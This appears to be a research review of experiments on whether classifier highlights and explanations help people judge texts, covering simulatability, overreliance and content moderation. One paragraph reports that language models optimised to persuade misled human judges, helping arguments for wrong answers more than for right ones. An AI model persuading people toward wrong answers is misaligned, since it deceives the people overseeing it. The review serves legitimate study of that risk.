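| The label "Threat" and two copies of the message with different words highlighted | Which highlight supports the label better? | Whether the passage looks convincing |

Asking people to guess a model's output is a common way to test explanations of all kinds. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term "simulatability" for how well an explanation helps people do this. Researchers can compare the guesses with the correct label or with the label the classifier chose. The two scores differ only on texts the classifier gets wrong, which are the cases a reviewer most needs to catch.

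### Guessing the label from the passage

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH in this way on film reviews and on MultiRC, the reading comprehension task in which a reader decides whether a proposed answer to a question is true. In one example, the question is what the only difference is between a mirror reflection and the actual image, and the proposed answer is "It is exactly the same". This answer is false because, according to the text, reflections are reversed.

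For each task, they took 100 texts and extracted passages containing about 30% of each film review and 20% of each MultiRC text. Three crowd workers judged each passage, and the table shows how often the majority chose the correct label. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Source of the passage | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, unbroken passage | 92% | 69% |
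| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 65% |
| REINFORCE selector, unbroken passage | 88% | 57% |
| REINFORCE selector, scattered words | 84% | 66% |
| Random unbroken passage | 84% | 65% |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 58% |

Readers who saw only the passages FRESH selected from film reviews classified 92% of the reviews correctly, only 8 points more than with random passages of the same length. Passages that long often include an opinion even when chosen at random. Readers were also almost as confident with the random passages, at 3.18 on a four-point scale compared with 3.31 for FRESH. FRESH's selection mattered more with scattered words, where it beat random choice by 22 points.

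On MultiRC, people got only four more texts in 100 right from FRESH's unbroken passages than from random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. People could usually do the task from the annotators' passages, so the machine-chosen passages must often have missed the relevant sentences.

This test may not suit some tasks. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) argues that a rationale needn't be enough on its own when the task requires reasoning. On common-sense questions, models were 5% to 12% more accurate when they had the question as well as the written explanation. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't make sense without the question.

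### How short the passage can be

Developers usually design select-then-predict models to pick the shortest passage that still produces the right label, assuming that people find short passages easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* by building a model that extracts passages of any chosen length and applying it to 100 film reviews that it had labelled correctly. Readers saw 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of a review and guessed whether the whole review was positive or negative.

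People will guess better when they see more words, regardless of which words they see. Shen and colleagues therefore made a random version at each length, with the same number of words in a similar number of pieces. No reader saw the same review twice, so nobody could piece a review together from several extracts. The study had 110 participants.

When passages were 10% of the text, readers were right 61% of the time with the model's passages and 63% of the time with random ones. The table gives F1 scores for longer passages.

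| Share of review shown | Negative reviews: model's passage | Negative reviews: random | Positive reviews: model's passage | Positive reviews: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The shortest passages were clearly not the best for these readers, but the two-point difference at 10% doesn't show that random words are better. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference at this length, but their test compares how often readers answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right.

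Averaged over the two kinds of review, the model's advantage over random text grew from 3 points at 20% to 10 points at 40%. Readers' accuracy began to level off at around 40%, while most earlier work on these reviews had extracted 10% to 30%.

The 40% figure probably doesn't transfer to other kinds of text. A tenth of an average film review is about 70 words, more than five times the length of the refund message. The study also covers only one model and one dataset. Its readers saw only the passage, whereas an employee can also read the words around a highlight.

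### Guessing the label without the passage

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports the opposite test. Yu and colleagues replaced the highlighted words in short descriptions of a beer's appearance with asterisks and asked two people to guess whether the rating was positive or negative. If the highlighted words had included everything informative, they should have guessed right only about half the time.

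After each guess, the readers also said whether the remaining text had given them enough information. Yu and colleagues asked for the guess first because people who can answer "unknown" may do so to save time.

| | Original selector | Label-first selector with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Texts the readers said were not enough | 43.5% | 54.0% |
| Correct guesses on the other texts | 69.0% | 66.3% |

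The selector trained with an adversary left less for people to use, as Yu and colleagues had intended, but readers weren't purely guessing with either selector. When readers said they didn't have enough to go on, their answers were right about 56% of the time with the original selector and 51% with the other (calculated from the table), so they seem to have been good at recognising when they were guessing.

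Tests with people and tests with classifiers gave different results about what the highlights left out. In Yu and colleagues' automatic test, a classifier trained on the leftover words did almost equally well for both selectors. It was probably using patterns that the readers didn't notice or didn't trust. The readers' results matter more for an employee, although there were only two readers.

Hiding the passage can reveal omissions that the ordinary test misses, such as a second threat elsewhere in the message. Passage length has to be equal in both kinds of test, because a system that highlighted the entire message would score perfectly on both.

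### Choosing the more convincing highlight

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) left the whole text visible and told readers the label. Each crowd worker saw two copies of a film review, with three sentences highlighted in each, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label or marked the two as equal.

Strout and colleagues compared highlights from two similar neural networks, one trained on sentences that people had marked and the other left to learn its own attention weights. They used the 166 reviews, out of 200, that both networks labelled correctly. Workers preferred the first network's highlights for 43% of the reviews and the second's for 20%, and considered them equal for 36%. In a separate comparison, workers preferred the second network's highlights to random sentences by 57% to 16%.

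The examples suggest why. For one positive review, the network trained on people's marks chose "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the other network's top choice was a plot description about the limits of New York society.

This is closer to the employee's screen than a passage alone, because workers see both the label and the full text. But the label was always right, and workers didn't have to decide whether it was. Their preferences show which highlight supported the label more convincingly, so they measure plausibility. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) uses a related design, in which a legal expert evaluates passages that several methods and another expert chose from European Court of Human Rights cases.

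### When the label is wrong

If readers saw only the first six words of the harmless message about collecting a cheque, nearly all of them would guess "threat". If the classifier had also mistakenly labelled the message a threat, the match would be counted as a success in an experiment that compared readers' guesses with the classifier's label. An employee who concluded from those six words that the message was a threat would be overrelying on the system.

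Suppose a classifier flags 100 messages as threats and is right about 80. One highlighter picks passages that make readers guess "threat" every time. With another, readers guess "threat" for 76 of the 80 real threats and for 8 of the 20 harmless messages. The first highlighter scores 100% for agreement with the classifier and the second scores 84%. But readers are right about 80 messages with the first and 88 with the second, so the highlighter with the higher score leads to more mistakes.

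Shen et al. and Strout et al. left out the texts their models had misclassified, so they could not observe this problem. Jain et al. compared people's guesses with the correct label, so a passage that misled readers would have lowered the score.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, deliberately included the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was more than 90% confident about each of the 100 product reviews and 100 scientific abstracts they used, but wrong about half of them. Readers saw up to three fragments of each text and guessed its category. An explanation method earned 1 point for a confident guess that matched the classifier's label, half a point for an unconfident match and nothing for "no preference". It lost 1 point for a confident guess of another category and half a point for an unconfident one.

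| Method | Reviews, label right | Reviews, label wrong | Abstracts, label right | Abstracts, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

LIME scored best overall, partly because its fragments were nearly as good at leading readers to wrong labels as to right ones. Fragments from DeepLIFT, which traces the classifier's output back through the network to the words, were much less convincing when the label was wrong. On misclassified product reviews, they didn't lead readers toward either label. That counts as a failure under the scoring, but an employee might be better off with fragments that are convincing only when the label is right.

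A developer might still prefer LIME. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that a convincing explanation of a mistake can help people understand a model's weakness and write new training examples to correct it. Strout and colleagues noticed a similar trade-off in the reviews that both their networks misclassified. The network trained on people's marks tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while the other highlighted more that supported the correct one. Their accuracy figures imply that there were only nine such reviews, so it remains unclear which behaviour is better.

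Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, trained a model to pick the best evidence for any label it was given, including a wrong one. Readers of beer and hotel reviews saw only the chosen words, after a warning that some selections would be deliberately misleading, for example by hiding the "not" in "not bad". When the words supported the wrong sentiment, readers still chose it 53% to 69% of the time, depending on which aspect was rated. Many of these passages came from remarks about a different aspect. For one beer whose appearance was rated positively, the model chose "really light body like water" as evidence for a negative rating, but this is a complaint about how the beer feels in the mouth.

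Correct answers are easier to support with a passage than wrong ones. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used school reading exams with four-option questions. A program picked the sentence that best supported one of the answers, and people answered the question from that sentence alone. The program's best sentences for wrong answers raised the share of readers who chose those answers from 15.8% to 31.1%. For right answers, the share rose from 52.5% to 74.6%. Readers who saw the sentences for all the answers together, about a fifth of the text, were right up to 73.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for readers of the full text.

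Training a system to be more persuasive can weaken that advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a single language model tried to convince a judge that an answer was correct. As the researchers optimised models to persuade, the judges' accuracy fell, and the optimisation helped models arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. When two models argued for opposing answers, the same optimisation made the judges more accurate.

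### Explanations from language models

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) applies the hidden-text design to language models that judge other models' responses, using written reasons as explanations instead of quoted passages. People read a judge's reasons in English, Norwegian or Urdu without seeing the responses, and identified which verdict the reasons supported. The two readers for each language agreed on 92% of 135 explanations. Agreement this high suggests that the reasons usually pointed clearly to one verdict, though not necessarily the right one. It is also easier to identify a verdict from written reasons than from a quotation, because written reasons can state the verdict.

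Other studies ask whether an explanation of one output helps people predict another. An explanation that just repeats the label has a harder time passing this test, because the reader has to apply it to a new case. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase experiment that tests whether readers predict better after seeing explanations.

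Many researchers now use a language model as the reader, as Hong and Roth did, because studies with people are hard to run on a large scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that such a reader can get the answer without using the explanation. People can do this too. Perez and colleagues' readers chose the right answer more than half the time even when they had no sentence to read, while random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

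## Experiments that vary the label and the highlight separately

To separate the effect of the label from that of the highlight, researchers need four groups of readers. One group sees only the text, one sees the text with the label, one sees the text with the highlight, and one sees the text with both. Two experiments had all four groups. Seeing the label raised readers' accuracy by almost 11 percentage points when they judged hotel reviews, but didn't raise it when they judged toxic comments.

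### Hotel reviews and a strong classifier

Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine, from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers had made up the rest. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, on 80% of the reviews. It labelled 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

Other crowd workers then judged those 320 reviews. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews after practising on three. They earned five cents per review and two cents more for each correct answer.

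| Shown with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Readers with no help did about as well as chance. Highlights without a label raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, which Lai and Tan suspect came from the practice reviews. One deceptive practice review had many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. Without such a clue, readers could do little with the highlights, which did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

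The label alone added 10.8 points, and the heatmap added another 10.6. The heatmap shaded the ten most heavily weighted words, with darker shading for heavier weights. It didn't show which label each word supported, so some of the shaded words in a review labelled "deceptive" may have counted towards "genuine".

To test whether the choice of shaded words mattered, Lai and Tan showed another group the label with the same number of words shaded at random. These readers followed the label 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for readers who saw the real heatmap. Both groups followed it significantly more often than readers who saw the label alone. Lai and Tan call this measure trust, although it is closer to reliance.

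Random shading also made readers more accurate. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the data in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) and estimated that the real heatmap raised readers' accuracy by 10 points over the label alone (95% CI 7 to 13), while the random one raised it by 7 (95% CI 3 to 10). Most of the heatmap's benefit may therefore not have depended on which words it marked.

The published averages also show how well readers told right labels from wrong ones. Readers followed an 87% accurate classifier 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time, so they must have accepted about 79% of its correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found that this difference was not statistically significant for this group. Readers with the heatmap were more accurate mainly because they followed a good classifier more often.

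Readers were just as uncritical of numbers. Lai and Tan falsely told further groups that the classifier was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. On a yes-or-no question, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, yet readers who saw that figure still did significantly better than readers who saw the label with no figure. They apparently took any number as a sign of quality. This advantage largely disappeared when the statement added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". An employee who sees "Threat, 0.91" could make the same mistake, especially since that score isn't an accuracy rate.

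### Toxic comments and a weak classifier

An explanation can raise readers' accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the classifier, if the classifier is much more accurate than they are. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tried to rule this out by choosing comments that their classifier often got wrong.

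Carton and colleagues had 54 crowd workers rate each of 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Other workers then predicted what share of the raters had called each comment toxic, choosing under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75%. The classifier chose the correct range for 86% of ordinary comments. The researchers picked a sample on which it was right half the time according to older ratings, but it was right only 37.5% of the time according to the new ones.

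Each group had 80 people, who judged 48 comments each and earned five cents for every correct answer. Those who saw the label read in the instructions that the classifier was "not entirely reliable". The highlights came from a three-network design that Carton and colleagues published in 2018. It is meant to mark every toxic passage and leaves comments that seem harmless unmarked.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
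|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.375 | 1 | 0.396 | 0.229 | |
| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Label | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Label and highlights | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Label and strongest passage only | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Label and keywords | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

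The false negatives and false positives in each row add up to the total number of wrong answers. "False negative" therefore seems to mean any answer that put a comment in too low a quarter, and "false positive" any answer that put it in too high a quarter.

Neither the label nor the highlights made readers more accurate. The small drops in accuracy could be due to chance. The study could also have missed a small benefit, because Carton and colleagues recruited only enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. But showing the label raised readers' agreement with the classifier from 43.2% to 53.5%, so they did better on the comments it got right and worse on those it got wrong.

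Highlights alone changed the kind of mistake people made. For every 100 comments, readers rated about eight more too low and about five fewer too high, and both changes were statistically significant. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the red words and paid less attention to the rest, which sometimes also contained toxic remarks. A shift toward ratings that are too low would be a problem in a threat inbox, where missing a threat is usually worse than checking a harmless complaint.

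When readers also saw the label, adding highlights made them less likely to agree that a comment was toxic and more likely to agree that it was harmless. Red words gave them something specific to dispute, and they seem to have taken the absence of red words as reassurance. If the classifier missed the remark about the office in the refund message, the employee might accept the absence of highlights more readily than a doubtful highlight.

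The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. Showing the label made people 1.7 seconds slower per comment, presumably because they had to compare it with their own opinion, and adding highlights to the label saved 1.9 seconds. When Carton and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 22 least accurate participants, the saving remained statistically significant, but the delay narrowly missed the usual threshold. Faster decisions may not be better, though, since Carton and colleagues point out that the delay may force people to resolve a disagreement with the classifier properly.

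The last two rows of the table give results for simpler highlights. One version kept only the single most toxic passage, and the other marked words from a fixed list of toxic terms, regardless of context. Neither version's results differed significantly from those of the full highlights. The comparison is weak because the classifier labeled about half the comments harmless, and those comments had little or no highlighting in any version. Still, the results give developers some reason to try a word list before building a more complicated highlighter.

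### The relative skill of reader and classifier

Carton and colleagues argue that an explanation is useful only if it helps people correct the classifier's mistakes more often than it makes them reject its correct answers. They expect this to be most likely when the person and the classifier are about equally accurate, since each can then catch some of the other's mistakes, whereas a much less accurate one would have little to add.

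This suggests a way to reconcile the two experiments. Suppose a reader's unaided accuracy is *h* and the classifier's is *m*. The reader replaces a share *s* of their own answers with the classifier's, picking which ones at random. Their new accuracy is

*h* + *s*(*m* − *h*)

The label helps if *m* is larger than *h* and does harm if it is smaller, even though the reader behaves in exactly the same way. The share *s* can be estimated from how much the reader's agreement with the classifier increases:

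*s* = (agreement with the label shown − agreement without it) / (1 − agreement without it)

Carton and colleagues report both agreement figures. On the hotel reviews, readers who weren't shown the label would agree with the classifier about 50.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent of the classifier's.

| | Unaided accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Answers replaced | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
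|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, label and heatmap | 51.1% | 87.0% | 57% | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Hotel reviews, label and random heatmap | 51.1% | 87.0% | 46% | 67.6% | about 69% |
| Toxic comments, label | 54.4% | 37.5% | 18% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| Toxic comments, label and highlights | 54.4% | 37.5% | 18% | 51.4% | 52.4% |

The formula predicts readers' accuracy to within about a point and a half each time. Readers did slightly better than it predicts, so they may have had some ability to choose which labels to follow, but the calculation is too rough to be sure. Relative skill accounts for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the two experiments.

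The heatmap made people follow the classifier's label more often on hotel reviews, but highlights didn't change how often people agreed with the label on toxic comments. One possible reason for the difference is that the warning about reliability made people more cautious. People also probably had firmer opinions about rudeness than about fake hotel reviews, and half the comments had little or no highlighting.

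Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) found in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* that a classifier more accurate than people doesn't help them if they ignore it. They collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week, some of them invented. A classifier correctly classified 69% of the statements it had not trained on, while people judging alone were right 50% of the time. Another group, who started with a slider set to the classifier's estimate and could move it anywhere, were right 51% of the time.

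The 19-point gap in skill left people plenty of room to improve. But those who saw the classifier's estimate agreed with the classifier 46.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for those who didn't, so the estimate replaced effectively none of their answers. Most of their adjustments were towards "truthful", and they caught only 25% of the lies, while the classifier caught 76%. A third group, who could move the slider by no more than 10 points in either direction, was 67% accurate. Nobody saw highlights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reason would have made people take the estimate more seriously.

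Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a text and a label cannot help an ideal reader who already has both, because it contains no new information. It can only help real people notice or use something they would otherwise miss, so its benefit depends on what they fail to get from the text by themselves. For hotel reviews, people's unaided judgments captured little of the available information, and both real and random heatmaps improved accuracy.

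Guo and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. The explanations contained little information beyond what people's own judgments already captured, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first. If employees already spot nearly every threat in the company's inbox, even very good highlights can't improve their accuracy much.

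Another option is to withhold the label until the reader has decided. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten datasets from earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's, to simulate a procedure in which a person and the classifier judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the classifier's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

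The main reason was that people didn't change their minds enough. When correct advice contradicted their own judgment, they adopted it only 34% of the time. They rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, but advice that contradicted them was more often right than wrong. For studies like Lai and Tan's, in which no one judged the same review both with and without advice, Berger and colleagues had to infer these rates by comparing groups.

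The procedure also clearly beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in only three, all involving hotel reviews. On these reviews, the second person, who settles disagreements, is nearly as likely to be wrong as right. If people are 51.1% accurate, the classifier is 87% accurate and their mistakes are independent, the procedure would be right about 70% of the time, below the 72.5% for the label and heatmap. It would also need a second person for about half the reviews.

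### Film genres and sentences to check

*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) describes an experiment on film genres in which exactly half of the classifier's labels were right. With this balance, persuading people to accept the labels cannot by itself improve their accuracy.

A classifier assigned two or three genres to each film from its plot summary, and 200 crowd workers decided whether all of the genres were correct. The workers always saw the genres. On some screens they also saw the classifier's confidence in each genre as a percentage. On others they could click a genre to highlight the sentences that had most influenced the choice, with stronger colours for more influential sentences. Each worker judged ten films with each of four displays.

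| Shown with the genres | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Seconds per film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 81% | 66% | 43.4 |
| Confidence | 57.7% | 82% | 67% | 45.5 |
| Highlights | 60.4% | 80% | 59% | 45.2 |
| Confidence and highlights | 62.2% | 83% | 59% | 45.0 |

The column for wrong labels is derived from the published rates of agreement. Showing confidence alone did not help. When people saw both confidence and highlights, they rejected more wrong labels but no more right ones, and took no longer to decide. Their accuracy was 4.5 points higher than with the plain display, a statistically significant gain. Highlights alone raised accuracy by 2.7 points through the same fall in overreliance, but that gain was not statistically significant.

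This is better evidence for highlights than the hotel reviews, because people following a good classifier more often can't explain it. It doesn't show what the label contributed, since no group judged the films without seeing the genres. Overreliance also remained high, as people with both features still accepted nearly six in ten wrong labels, although the instructions had warned them that the system made mistakes.

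A highlight can expose a classifier's mistake. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled a film as crime and highlighted a sentence describing the main character as "an L.A. insurance agent with a problem on his hands". Qu and colleagues think the word "agent" misled it. A reader can see that this sentence is poor evidence of crime. Similarly, if a customer wrote "this delay is killing me" and the system highlighted "killing" as a threat, the employee would see the problem at once.

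Toxic comments offer fewer chances of this kind. Carton and colleagues suggest that people could already see which words were offensive but had difficulty predicting how many others would object. A highlight cannot help much with that prediction. Qu and colleagues also tied each highlight to a particular genre, which mattered because people could then ask whether the sentence supported that genre. The red marks on toxic comments meant the same thing whichever quarter the classifier had chosen.

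Confidence scores seem to have helped people decide where to look. When scores were shown, people divided their time less evenly among the genres, concentrating on some and skipping others. Qu and colleagues suggest that a low score prompts people to question the highlighted sentences, while a high one needs only a quick check. An employee who sees "threat 0.91, disclosing a location 0.55" could start with the evidence for the doubtful location label.

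Qu and colleagues also report that their features helped most with difficult genres. For films labelled as period pieces, accuracy rose from 38.1% with the plain display to 51.1% with highlights. This was the only statistically significant difference of its kind among 16 genres, and testing 16 genres would produce about one such result by chance. But fantasy, mystery and war films showed the same tendency, so the idea is worth testing properly.

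### Random and nonsensical highlights

Lai and Tan's random shading made people follow the classifier more. In the master's thesis *Trust in automated decision making*, Papenmeier (2019) found that random highlights could reduce trust.

Participants played a social media administrator who had to keep offensive language away from teenagers. They first judged 15 tweets alone, then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's label shown. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. The 3% classifier was so inaccurate because Papenmeier had trained it on reversed labels. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the classifier, others saw them on four random words, and the rest saw no highlights. Afterwards they completed a questionnaire. The table gives the average trust scores of the 286 people who completed the study and passed an attention check.

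| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

For the 76% classifier, random highlights significantly lowered trust, while real ones made no difference. For the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered it. Neither kind raised trust above the level for the label alone, even for the 3% classifier. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), the paper version of the thesis, suggests that people lose trust when an explanation conflicts with how they think the system works.

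Papenmeier's results differ from Lai and Tan's partly because the two studies measured trust differently. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the label, while Papenmeier's table shows what people reported in a questionnaire. Papenmeier also counted how often people changed their first answers. With the 76% classifier, people switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one in 12% of possible cases with real highlights, 11% with random ones and 9% with none, so the drop in reported trust did not make them less likely to follow bad advice. They may have benefited less from good advice when the highlights were random, switching from a wrong answer to the classifier's right one in 21% of possible cases, compared with 31% with real highlights and 30% with none.

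People's behaviour with the 97% classifier is harder to interpret. They reported the most trust when they saw no highlights, but they adopted its mistakes most often when they saw real highlights. The result about mistakes depends on only seven people across the three groups, because the classifier made so few mistakes.

The task probably mattered as well. Most people have a good idea of which words make a tweet offensive, so highlights on "the" and "today" look silly. With hotel reviews, few people know which words indicate a fake. The real heatmap might emphasise "my" or "Chicago", so highlights on random words would not look much stranger. If this explanation is right, bad highlights are most dangerous when reviewers know least about the task, which may be true of new employees.

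The order of the steps could also have made a difference. Papenmeier's participants had committed to an answer before they saw the label, while Lai and Tan's saw everything at once and had no earlier answer to defend. An experiment that used random highlights on both kinds of text, with the same measures and the same order, could distinguish between these explanations.

### Crowd workers, older classifiers and missing rules

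Almost all participants in these experiments were crowd workers or other online volunteers. They judged between 5 and 48 texts each, usually for a few cents per text. That is too little practice to learn which of a classifier's highlights to distrust. An employee who handles the same inbox every day might learn this within a week, but might equally have stopped looking at the highlights by then.

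In some of the experiments, the classifier also made an unusual proportion of mistakes. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was far more toxic than ordinary comments and that their classifier did far worse on it than it normally would. Both facts probably made participants more sceptical. A reviewer whose classifier is wrong once a day may be less alert than someone who sees a classifier fail on every second comment.

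None of the main experiments gave people a written policy to apply. For toxic comments, the correct answer was the opinion of other crowd workers; for films, it was genre information from an existing dataset; and for hotel reviews, it was whether the writer had made the review up. Kleinberg and Verschuere add that people who made up reviews had typically never been to the hotel, so the classifier may have detected unfamiliarity with the hotel rather than dishonesty. If a company's definition of a threat required, for instance, a mention of violence, the employee could check the highlighted words against it, which could make a highlight more useful than it was for toxic comments.

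The classifiers were simple by current standards. Lai and Tan used classifiers that add up word weights, as did Qu and colleagues, and Carton and colleagues used an older type of neural network. The recent reanalyses by Guo and colleagues and by Berger and colleagues reuse the same decisions, so they don't test newer systems. The arithmetic of relative skill applies to any classifier, but newer models can write persuasive reasons, which may change how often people follow the models' predictions.

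Written reasons don't necessarily make a difficult task easy. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 2,452 people read texts with an explanation beside each one and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. Before the researchers optimised the explanations, people were right 51.3% of the time, almost the same as unaided readers of hotel reviews. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI ones, even though they learned the correct answer after every decision. The overall figure doesn't show whether the explanations helped, because it isn't compared with results for readers who had none.

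*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) returns to fake reviews and compares highlights with written explanations. Participants made only a few positive remarks about the highlights. They wanted fewer marked words, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Several suggested combining a written explanation with selective highlighting. These preferences may not match what improves decisions, but they identify a gap in Lai and Tan's display, where a reader who sees "my" in dark blue can't tell that the classifier associates it with invented reviews.

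## Experiments with content moderation tasks

Unlike most crowd workers, professional moderators apply a written policy to hundreds of posts a day. Calabrese and colleagues tested explanations on 25 moderators at Snapchat, none of them new hires. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts, of which 800 were shown alone, 800 with the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged spans. The tags combine rationales and labels by giving each marked phrase its own label.

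When shown only the post, the fastest moderator averaged 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest averaged 45. Because of this variation, Calabrese and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each moderator a separate baseline and also adjusted for post length.

| Compared with the post alone | Change in seconds per post | Moderators clearly faster | No clear change | Clearly slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
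| Rule | 0.02 ± 0.32 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Tagged spans | −1.34 ± 0.32 | 9 | 13 | 3 |

Showing the rule did not change moderators' speed. Showing tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds from an average of 18.14, or 7.4%. Neither display significantly changed accuracy. The ±0.32 on the time saving probably understates how much it could vary with other moderators, because the model uses a single tag effect for all moderators, and the effect clearly differed between them.

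*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate that platform moderators review 600 to 800 items a day. If the tags save 1.34 seconds per item, they would save 13 to 18 minutes per shift. This figure is rough because many of those items include images or video.

In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the tagged spans, two preferred the rule and two had no preference. Fifteen had consistently used the tags, while only two had consistently used the rule. Another 20 had looked at the rule when in doubt, and three had ignored it.

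### Human-made tags with planted mistakes

These explanations came from PLEAD, a collection of 3,535 posts in which human annotators, rather than a classifier, had tagged the relevant spans. The best published model for producing such tags, from 2022, had an F1 score of only about 53%. Calabrese and colleagues argue that if explanations were wrong half the time, an experiment couldn't show how useful correct ones are or which type works best.

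The experiment used the human tags instead, with mistakes added to imitate a fairly good system. Of every 100 posts, 80 broke the policy and had a correct explanation, 10 broke the policy but had a wrong explanation, and 10 were harmless but presented as violations.

The researchers created the mistakes by inventing tags or removing important ones. In one harmless post, the writer asks whether women like her are scum and answers "Shut up". The original tags mark "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult. Without that tag, the remaining ones make the post look like an attack on women. In another post, which calls people from Muslim countries terrorists, the altered tags marked the writer's trans boyfriend as the target. The researchers edited the mistakes by hand to keep them plausible, because they feared moderators who noticed silly errors would stop using the explanations.

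The 7.4% is therefore an estimate of how much time moderators could save with a much better tagger than was then available. Some moderators still criticised the tags' accuracy. If half the tags had been wrong, checking them might have taken longer than reading the post without them.

The wrong explanations did not significantly reduce accuracy, either on the harmless posts or on the violations with the wrong tags. This is encouraging because the crowd workers in earlier experiments often followed a classifier's mistakes. But overall accuracy is a weak measure here, because nine in ten posts broke the policy and a moderator who always pressed "violation" would have scored about 90%. When the moderators saw only the post, their scores ranged from 73% to 92%.

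The answers counted as correct are also open to question. They came from the dataset's annotators, whereas platforms normally treat their moderators' decisions as the standard. Calabrese and colleagues adjusted some answers to fit Snapchat's policy, for example by counting threats against people outside protected groups as violations. Even so, some of the moderators' decisions that were scored as mistakes may have been reasonable readings of the policy.

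### Which display came first

Of the nine moderators who started with the tags, three were slower with them, two were faster and four showed no clear change. Of the 16 who saw the tags later, seven were faster with them and none were slower.

Calabrese and colleagues suspect that moderators needed time to get used to the posts, whichever display they used. Almost half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual ones, for instance in slang and topics. The researchers had discarded the first 20 posts with each display to allow for adjustment, but 20 may not have been enough.

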